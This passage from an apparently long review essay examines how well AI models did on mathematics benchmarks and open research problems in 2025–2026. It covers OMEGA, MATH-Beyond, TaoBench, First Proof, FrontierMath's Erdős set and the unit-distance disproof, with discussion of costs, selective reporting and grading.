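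Training raised the model's score on one type of polygon problem from 13% to over 80%, but it added six points or less on most compositional problems, which combine two such skills. On transformative problems, the model mostly scored under 20% before training and often 0% afterwards. Its score on one of these, finding the rank of a matrix, fell from 70% to 40%. A likely reason is that training had rewarded the standard method, so the model kept using it where it no longer worked.

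These results come from one small model after a short period of training. Companies train far larger models on far more varied problems, and the training data for many of those models will include the subtraction trick. A newer model might therefore do well on the transformative problems by recalling the trick, which would not show that it can invent one.

Sun and colleagues also tested four models from early 2025 without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four were nearly perfect on the easiest levels and fell to around zero on the hardest. On one counting problem, 32 attempts at the sixth level produced no correct answers, although a simple program would need to track only 36 intermediate results. As the matrices grew, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of DeepSeek-R1's working at the first level to under 40% at the seventh, and guesses about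 the answer took its place.

That part of the result is now out of date, since newer models have saturated even FrontierMath's Tier 4. A model that can run code can also avoid the long calculations by using a program to compute the answers, as the researchers did.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*OMEGA* suggests that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens methods a model already has. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many open base models (models that researchers use as the starting point for further training) solve nearly all of MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and of the 2024 AIME when they have 1,024 attempts at each problem. If the correct solution was already among those attempts, reinforcement learning may only have made it more frequent, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues call sharpening.

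The argument is weaker than it looks for the AIME, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. Models don't guess at random, but one of 1,024 attempts could still reach the right answer without a correct solution.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then built a benchmark that base models could not pass through repeated attempts. They filtered 53,682 competition problems and kept a sample of those that a seven-billion-weight model had failed 16 times. To ensure the stored answers were right, they kept only the problems that o4-mini or GPT-5 mini could solve within two attempts. They ran 21 open models, with up to eight billion weights each, 1,024 times on every remaining problem. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed, and 41 that all 11 base models failed.

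One of the 41 is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

PURPLE − COMET = TEAM

The solution is 104138 − 97286 = 6852. The puzzle uses ten letters, so there are only 3,628,800 ways to assign the digits, and a short program could try them all. GPT-5 rated how hard the 41 problems are for people, and none scored above 6.5 out of 10.

The main measure is the expansion rate, which is the share of a base model's failed problems that its further-trained version can solve in 1,024 attempts. Three models with 1.5 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning, had rates between 5% and 10%. A fourth, with seven billion weights and a training method that encouraged more varied attempts, reached 21%. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions reached 59% and 66%.

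So the small networks could solve many of these problems once a teacher had shown them how, but they rarely worked out how on their own. Zeng and colleagues' models similarly learned to use zero from a few dozen examples. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen3 models had a different starting point and different training.

The benchmark included only problems that o4-mini or GPT-5 mini had answered correctly, so at least one of these stronger models could already solve each problem when the benchmark appeared. That makes it hard to extend the conclusion to commercial systems. OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning, but it has not published how much of their ability came from reinforcement learning, from worked solutions or from a better base model. The evidence for sharpening is good for open models of this size in 2025 but thin for larger models.

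### Altered arithmetic

A model cannot rely on remembered sums if the rules of arithmetic change. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) altered calculations from GSM8K in nine ways. One rule adds five to every result, so 123 + 10 equals 138. Another reverses the digits of each number, adds the reversed numbers, and reverses the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223.

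The researchers told the model the rule, showed it examples, or did both. They averaged the results over five test sets of 405 problems each.

| Model | Rule, no examples | 512 examples, no rule | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 83.5% | 65.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.5% | 38.7% | 72.2% |

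Without a rule or examples, most models scored just under 20%, which is how often the ordinary answer happens to be right. Every model in the table except GPT-5 did better with a one-line rule than with 512 examples. With few examples, the models tended to fall back on ordinary arithmetic. With more, they tried to apply a new rule but made mistakes in carrying it out.

Giving a model only a few examples can also be unfair. If the rule swaps the digits 1 and 2, a sum without either digit gives no information about the rule. This can't explain failures when the model is given 512 examples.

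Training for mathematics did not help. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the version Alibaba had specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the examples. This is some evidence against treating a high score on mathematics benchmarks as a sign of general reasoning ability, at least in models of this size.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, had already closed most of the gap by the time the results came out. It inferred rules from examples better than it followed a description alone, so only the smaller models can fairly be said to struggle to infer rules. The rules are also all simple combinations of operations that the models know. Guessing that the digits are in reverse order takes some flexibility, but not a new concept.

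### New names and new definitions

Lean allows a similar experiment with proofs, because a computer can check a proof even if its vocabulary is strange. The Natural Number Game, which Kevin Buzzard and Jon Eugster wrote for teaching, builds arithmetic from 0 and an operation that gives the next number. Its rules for addition are that a + 0 = a and that a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. An early exercise is to prove that 0 + n = n, which isn't one of the rules. This is true when n is 0, and if it is true for n, the second rule makes it true for the number after n.

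*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) replaces the names in 68 such problems with random characters, in stages from light misspelling to complete gibberish. A model then has to prove, for example, that combining one meaningless string with another gives back the second, using only the rules it is given. Li ran five models five times on each problem at each stage.

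The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a statistically significant drop. Li found no significant change for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2, though all five models took longer. Li concludes that models built for reasoning can follow the logic without familiar names. That is probably right, but failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that there was none, and GPT-5's result (p = 0.086) was fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

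Li also admits that the renamed problems keep the structure of ordinary arithmetic, which a strong model might recognise. No model mentioned the connection in its answers, but the test can't rule out that one noticed it, particularly as OpenAI doesn't show users GPT-5's full reasoning.

A more demanding test changes the definitions themselves. Most Lean training data use Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which he has also written in Lean, constructs much of its mathematics from scratch. For instance, it defines an integer as a formal difference between two natural numbers. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 150 of the book's exercises with equivalent versions that use Mathlib's definitions. People with experience of Lean checked the pairs and corrected 33 of the translations, all of which GPT-5.1 had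 accepted as equivalent.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Solved with Mathlib's definitions | Solved with Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 73% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 65% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 61% | 46% |

The specialised provers lost 26 percentage points on average, while the three general models lost between 13 and 23. Taylor and colleagues conclude that skill with Mathlib does not transfer reliably to unfamiliar definitions.

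However, the two versions may require different amounts of work. With Mathlib, a model can cite thousands of theorems that it knows from training. With Tao's definitions, it received only what Lean needs to interpret the statement, and Taylor and colleagues note that successful proofs often need more. A mathematician would also be slower if she had to prove every basic fact about a new kind of integer before starting the exercise. The drop therefore measures both unfamiliarity and extra work. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are about a year old, and stronger models have since appeared.

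### Reinventing known ideas

None of these tests requires a model to come up with a concept of its own. Two experiments from 2026 get closer.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, chose 20 classic algorithms and tried to make models forget them one at a time. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Training a model from scratch without any mention of the algorithm would be cleaner, but they judged it too expensive. They then gave the model a problem that the algorithm solves. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the problem was to invent a method that finds the shortest routes from one point in a network, with a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points. The model could run code, and any method counted as a success if a program found it correct and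 fast enough.

They tested two versions of Qwen3 with four billion weights and Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion, each 128 times per algorithm. The Gemma model recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of its attempts and the better Qwen model in 56%. But without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. One of the nine is a very short algorithm for finding the item that makes up more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and a counter, adds one for each match, subtracts one for each mismatch, and takes a new candidate whenever the counter reaches zero. With step-by-step hints, the better Qwen model and the Gemma model each recovered all 20 at least once.

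Zhao and colleagues treat these scores as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent, since some knowledge of the algorithms probably survived. But after the Gemma model had forgotten the Hungarian algorithm, which matches workers to jobs at the lowest cost, its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 82% to 53%, so its failure to reinvent the algorithm could be partly due to a general loss of ability. The better Qwen model kept nearly all of its AIME score after the same treatment and still failed, so a general loss of ability does not explain every failure.

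They also ran a milder test on larger models, with up to 31 billion weights, in which they left the weights unchanged and only stopped the models from writing an algorithm's name. Across four models, the success rate fell by 23 points on average, but the models still solved an average of 92.5% of the tasks at least once. Because the models still knew the algorithms, the drop shows how much they rely on names to recall what they know. It does not show how well larger models would reinvent an algorithm, which Zhao and colleagues leave as an open question.

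In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a machine the task of recovering a concept from geometry. For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler conjectured in 1758 that the result is always 2, but it is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Mathematicians did not explain the difference until 1895. Homology describes a surface's separate pieces and holes with quantities that can also be used to calculate this number, giving 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the frame.

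Their system has one part that proposes formulas to fit data about many surfaces, another that chooses which surfaces the first part gets data on, and a prover. The prover's success or failure affects what the system proposes next. Running on an ordinary laptop, the system found statements that link the two ways of calculating Euler's number, although nobody had given it either definition.

This is an example of a machine arriving at a useful definition, but the proposer is not a language model. It searches through formulas built from symbols the researchers supplied, and each of the three homology quantities is one supplied quantity minus another. The system could express the concept, in Fodor's sense, from the start, and the researchers made it easier to find by choosing symbols for a concept they already knew.

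Language models can help with this kind of search. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system where a language model writes small programs that score how promising a mathematical concept is. In elementary number theory and finite fields, these programs led to more discoveries than scoring rules written by people.

### From artificial tasks to research

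Some of these weaknesses would matter in research. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, notes that competition problems are mostly self-contained, while research theorems depend on special definitions and earlier lemmas. Some models in *TaoBench* lost a third of their successes when the definitions changed, and such models would probably struggle with research theorems for the same reason. This failure is therefore a better guide to research than a failure to solve a letter puzzle.

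Other failures depend on restrictions that don't apply in research. Researchers can let a model run code, look things up and try thousands of times, and use Lean to pick out the correct proofs. The average score then matters much less than the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Sharpening is also more valuable than it sounds, because a model that finds a proof once in ten attempts is far more useful than one that finds it once in a thousand. But repetition doesn't help if each attempt has practically no chance of success, as with the nine algorithms.

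It also matters whether a weakness shrinks as models improve. On altered arithmetic, GPT-4o mini scored 47% from examples alone and GPT-5 scored 87%, so it would have been wrong to assume that newer models would fail as the older one did. Every model in *TaoBench* did worse with the new definitions, which suggests that this weakness is more persistent, although all of the models date from 2025. For transformative problems and forgotten algorithms, there are no results from a comparable series of models, so it would be a guess to assume that GPT-6 Astra shares those failures.

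Moravec's paradox applies here too, so a model that fails at something easy may still succeed at something hard. *TCS-BENCH* argues that the best AI agents now achieve more in active research than standard benchmarks can measure. There is less evidence on the narrower question of whether models can form new abstractions. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) discusses the zero experiment and treats the question as still open, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that nobody may ever find an effective test for transformational creativity.

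One difficulty is that researchers can only test for concepts they already have. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) proposes that new concepts are usually short and new counterexamples usually long, but like Litt it relies on later use to confirm that a concept is new. A model could fail to rediscover zero and still introduce another definition that turns out to matter, and no test with a stored answer would give it credit for that.

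## Scores on problems that nobody had solved

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had announced solutions to dozens of open problems. They look like better evidence of research ability than any exam, but Terence Tao argued in a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians that little of it came from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom list four weaknesses he found. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They often leave out how many attempts they made and what the computing cost. Mathematicians may have guided the model, and outsiders cannot tell how much. Parts of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had compared models systematically on the same problems, so it was unclear which model was the first able to solve them.

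OpenAI's August announcement of ten results by its Astra model had several of these weaknesses. OpenAI said that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that it had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. It was also unclear how much the results depended on Astra in particular. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then, however, people knew the problem was within reach, which was an advantage.

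In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that were missing from the website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks Erdős's problems.

A benchmark can avoid most of these weaknesses because its designers fix the problems, the budget and the instructions in advance and report every result. They can avoid overlap with the literature by using questions with unpublished answers or questions that nobody has answered.

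### First Proof

In February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from the team's own research, with unpublished answers. Each question has a proof of at most five pages. The team posted the answers online in encrypted form, gave anyone a week to try the questions, and then released the answers.

The first round was hard to interpret. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers had tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up. OpenAI said that an internal model had probably solved six in a week-long effort involving human experts, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel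 Litt estimated that all the models together had solved "maybe eight" and said they had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check, and that in some cases it was hard to tell how much the AI had done without human guidance.

For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Mathematicians submitted questions with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and recorded beforehand how hard they thought each question was. They also tried the questions on several commercial models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the ten questions on the final list. This screening makes the test somewhat harder than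 a random sample of research questions.

The organisers then gave four systems 24 hours to answer all ten questions without human help. One was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses from academic teams, programs that call commercial models many times and check and combine the results. One harness lost an answer to a technical fault, leaving 39 solutions. Thirty specialists graded these, two or three to each solution, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had errors so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction.

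Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines the successes of four systems and is not a 70% score for any one of them. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its harness, also called ProofCouncil, passed six at about $350 per problem. GPT-5.5 Pro passed four of the nine problems on which the two could be compared, at about $12 per problem.

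One of the problems shows what the referees had to judge. Suppose that several coins each come up heads with probability p, and that each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are? It is easy to find values of p for which this fails:

- Take two coins of weight 1/2, with p between 1/2 and 1. Both must come up heads, which has probability p², and p² is less than p.
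- Take three coins of weight 1/3, with p between 1/3 and 1/2. At least two must come up heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, and this is also less than p.

The difficult case is p below 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, proved the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it with a conjecture from another part of combinatorics that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil did not find this connection, but it proved the inequality whenever p = 2/k for a whole number k ≥ 6, which the referees thought was new. Neither proof covers every p below 1/3. Graders could not have used a stored answer for this problem.

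Another problem shows how much a model can get from one paper. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved, after working on the question on and off for about four years, that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof he changed the setting to strips made of triangles that stretch and shrink, so that a system could not simply cite his theorem. Three of the four systems solved the problem by translating his proof into the new setting. Two of them even reused his labels without citing the paper, which the referees regarded as grounds for rejecting a human author's submission.

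One system gave a less derivative solution to a question about randomly fluctuating equations, which had taken its three authors four to five weeks. The system's route differed from theirs and impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry question that Larry Guth of MIT had solved in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. The time a problem takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve it. The referees also complained that solutions often explained the routine steps in detail and skipped over the hardest one.

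The third round, in October, had ten new problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. Wrong answers now lost marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution (First Proof, 2026). The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the underlying models.

| System | Main underlying model | Problems correct, of 10 |
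|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra on its own | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each problem. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, but its run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, a difference of over $900 for each extra problem. More calls to a model do not always help, since MerLean also used Astra and did worse than Astra alone. Siege left five problems unanswered, so the referees had no wrong proofs to read for those.

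Astra's score of seven out of ten is a rough measurement, because a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93% on such problems could plausibly produce it. The two rounds used different problems and different marking, so the improvement between them does not measure progress precisely. First Proof still tests models on solved problems, since each problem's author already had a short proof.

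### Answers that a program can check

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses unsolved problems. It began with a pilot in January 2026 and had 50 problems by the end of July. Because there are no stored answers to compare with, it relies on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One of them asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, far too many to try.

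Epoch had mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board reviewed them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets out four classes:

| Class | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but it is not a priority for any large research programme |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher would be happy if this were typical of her work |
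| Major Advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would take notice |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and it could be among the best results of the year |

This format leaves out most of mathematics, since most open problems require a proof of a general statement rather than an object. Epoch accepts that AI may be especially good at the kind of problem the format includes. It also guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, because the object may not exist or may be too large to check. A percentage score would therefore mean little, so Epoch instead records which problems have been solved and removes them from the benchmark.

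In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first AI solution to one of the problems, a Moderately Interesting one about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch's tests. In July Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. That may have been the right decision, but a benchmark that drops problems after a model has solved them tends to understate what models can do. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported a second AI solution in August.

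Deciding which solutions to credit to AI is harder. On 12 August Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher had credited three people and Claude. Another problem, from Galois theory, asks whether M23, a group with 10,200,960 elements, can arise from an equation with whole-number coefficients. A team solved it with AI, but one member said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, so on 11 August Epoch credited the humans.

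In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. It recommends counting these as AI solutions when an analysis has only two categories. A result like the one about M23 can therefore move from the human category to the AI category without any change in who did what. Only solutions without human direction count directly toward the claim that models are close to doing research alone, but both kinds count directly toward the claim that models will soon help produce new mathematics.

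### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* requires proofs, so it can include general statements as well as objects, and AI must solve the problems without human help. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems of widely varying difficulty. Many of the ones AI solved early on were obscure and needed only a small change to a known technique. Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website in August 2026, aiming for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. A solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

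Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, and the model has to prove either the statement or its negation. The model has no internet access, but it can use Lean's library, computer algebra software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program then checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement, so a model cannot succeed by changing a definition.

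GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Taking the limit of $300 for every attempt, Astra's solutions cost

68 × $300 / 2 = $10,200 each.

The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. Leaving out the failed attempts, as companies usually do, would understate the cost of a solution by a factor of about forty.

Epoch calculated costs using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. At Astra's prices, the whole run cost about $37,000 and produced all three solutions, or roughly $12,000 per solution.

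Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets and a different set-up. The number of conjectures solved at least once rose to five, at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
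| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the extra money went on problems that Astra never solved. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, two to five at each, and all of them failed. Astra's record on problems 548 and 571 suggests a one-in-three chance of success per attempt on those two. With the same chance on the other 56, two attempts at each would have solved more than half of them. Its chance on most of the list must therefore have been much lower, and repeating the attempts at this budget would be an expensive way to make progress.

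The problems that Astra solved were not minor. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. One example is {1, 2, 4, 8}. Another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of size n must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough.

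Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about networks of points and links. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that a network with n points has at most (k − 2)n/2 links if it does not contain a given tree with k points. For the simplest interesting tree, three points in a row, this means that a network with more than n/2 links must have two links that meet at a point. Astra's proof takes all n! orderings of the points and adds up the number of links from the first point in each ordering. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Induction shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the network does not contain the tree. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives the conjecture. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

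### From 97.6% to 3%

The same model took all these tests within about two months, which makes the comparison with the saturated benchmarks fairly direct.

| Test | Did anybody already have a solution? | What the model had to submit | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | yes | an exact answer | 97.6% |
| First Proof, third round | yes, unpublished | a written proof | 7 of 10 |
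| FrontierMath Erdős | no | a proof in Lean | 2 of 68 (3%) |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and 0% on the Erdős problems. These differences do not measure a single missing ability, because several conditions change from one row to the next.

First Proof differs from Tier 4 mainly in requiring an argument rather than just an answer. A model that guesses a correct formula from a pattern can score on Tier 4, but a referee would not accept the guess on First Proof. The samples are small, but a model with a true success rate of 97.6% would get three or more of ten problems wrong only about once in 700 tests, so the drop is probably real.

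The Erdős problems are harder because they are the ones left unsolved after other people and models had tried. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five problems of the same calibre by August, so he could not include them in his list. If he had, and if Astra could also have solved them within the budget, Astra would have scored between 7% and 10%. Once a model solves an open problem, later benchmarks of open problems can't include it, so a model could become much better at mathematics while the score on each new list stayed low.

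The requirement to use Lean lowers the score further, by an amount that nobody knows. An OpenAI model's written proof refuting Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that translating it into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the argument used a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A model that found such an argument on the Erdős benchmark would almost certainly run out of money before Lean accepted the proof, and would score the same as a model with no ideas. Bloom describes the proofs for problems 74, 126 and 548 as elementary or short, which fits this explanation. Astra may have had good ideas about other problems that needed more machinery, but they would not appear in the score.

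Letting referees read ordinary proofs would remove that difficulty and be fairer than the strict test in Lean, which misses some successes. But referees' verdicts are less certain than Lean's, and First Proof needed thirty specialists for ten problems, which would be hard to repeat for every new model.

In a related test in October, *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave some newer models questions that had been open at the start of the year but had since been answered. Seven models tried 40 of these questions, with three hours per question, and had to submit their proofs in Lean. Without web access, GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four, and the other five models solved at most three each. With web access, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 27. But of the 181 solutions that the models found in total with web access, 167 came from attempts in which the model had downloaded a published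 solution.

AI had supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 answers. In 21 of those cases the AI was OpenAI's, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have learned something about the answers from its predecessors. Yao and colleagues removed these 21 questions and any that were answered before the model's training ended. GPT-6.1 Sol had solved four of the remaining 15 without the web.

Persistence also affected the scores. GPT-6.1 Sol solved only two questions when it could stop at any time, and seven when the researchers kept telling it to continue until the time ran out. Without such prompting, the OpenAI and Anthropic models stopped working on a typical question within a few minutes. Such tests therefore partly measure how well somebody has set the model up, and companies preparing an announcement have a strong incentive to do this well.

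Interpreting a score of 3% also requires a human comparison, which none of these tests has. Mathematicians had failed for decades to solve Bloom's 68 conjectures, and a good mathematician with three days for each would very probably solve none. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, says that AI systems have become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", and a 3% success rate is compatible with that claim. A mathematician chooses only a few problems in a career and can't risk failing at most of them, whereas a company can try thousands at once and publish the solutions that work.

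## What models proved in 2026, and how much of it was new

Success rates such as Astra's two in 68 show how often a model solves an open problem, but not what ideas the solutions use. Someone who accepts the argument from zero would expect the solutions to combine known ideas in new ways. To check this, we need to know what people gave the model in each of the main results of 2026, what the model added, and whether specialists had seen the ideas before.

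### Unit distances

The conjecture that an OpenAI model refuted in May concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 has about 2n such pairs. Erdős did better in 1946 by shrinking the grid. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 16 at distance 1. That gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the count grows very slowly, staying below n^1.0001 for large enough n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

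The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton has since shown that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026). Nine mathematicians, Sawin among them, wrote a companion paper with a shortened proof and their opinions of it: Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The construction works roughly like this:

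1. A point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + b√−1, with a and b whole. Number theorists know larger number systems of the same kind, in which each number has a position in f different planes at once.
2. A suitable system contains many numbers that lie exactly one unit from zero in every one of the f planes. Adding one of these to any other number moves it by one unit in every plane.
3. Take all the numbers of the system that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane, and keep only their positions in the first plane. No two land on the same spot, and numbers that were one unit apart still are.
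4. Let f grow. Each extra plane multiplies the number of points by some constant and the number of neighbours per point by another. If these constants were 1,000 and 2, there would be n = 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each. Since 2^f is about n^0.1, that makes roughly n^1.1 pairs.

Erdős's construction stays in one plane, so it never gets the benefit of the fourth step.

The number systems must not become too sparse as f grows. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build infinite towers of number systems that meet this condition, and the number theorist Hendrik Lenstra had used such towers to construct codes. According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea was to let f grow in this problem.

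Sawin explains why a mathematician with the same starting idea might have dropped it. With any single number system, however exotic, the calculation gives exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

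People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI ran a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the mathematics in one attempt. People then checked the proof, improved the write-up with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and simplified the argument. Sawin noticed, for example, that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had used.

The nine mathematicians disagree about how impressive this is. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thinks it shows that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood, another number theorist, believes that the experts on the companion paper would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's solution. But she adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them, or to look for a counterexample at all. Her claim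 is about people who already know where to look, and working that out was much of the difficulty.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposes a way to measure this. Suppose an expert needs k yes-or-no hints to find a proof, and then time t to complete it. The difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without hints could try every combination of answers. Ten hints would take 1,024 tries, and 40 would take about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, he thinks a few fairly generic hints would help a lot: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's construction, and try number systems of growing size. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more, because it relied on several surprising ideas.

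Gowers's measure puts recombination and new concepts on one scale, which fits Tsimerman's view that they differ only in degree. Gowers notes a weakness, that a hint can be short and still very surprising. "Look for a counterexample" is one bit, but few would have guessed it because nearly everyone believed the conjecture.

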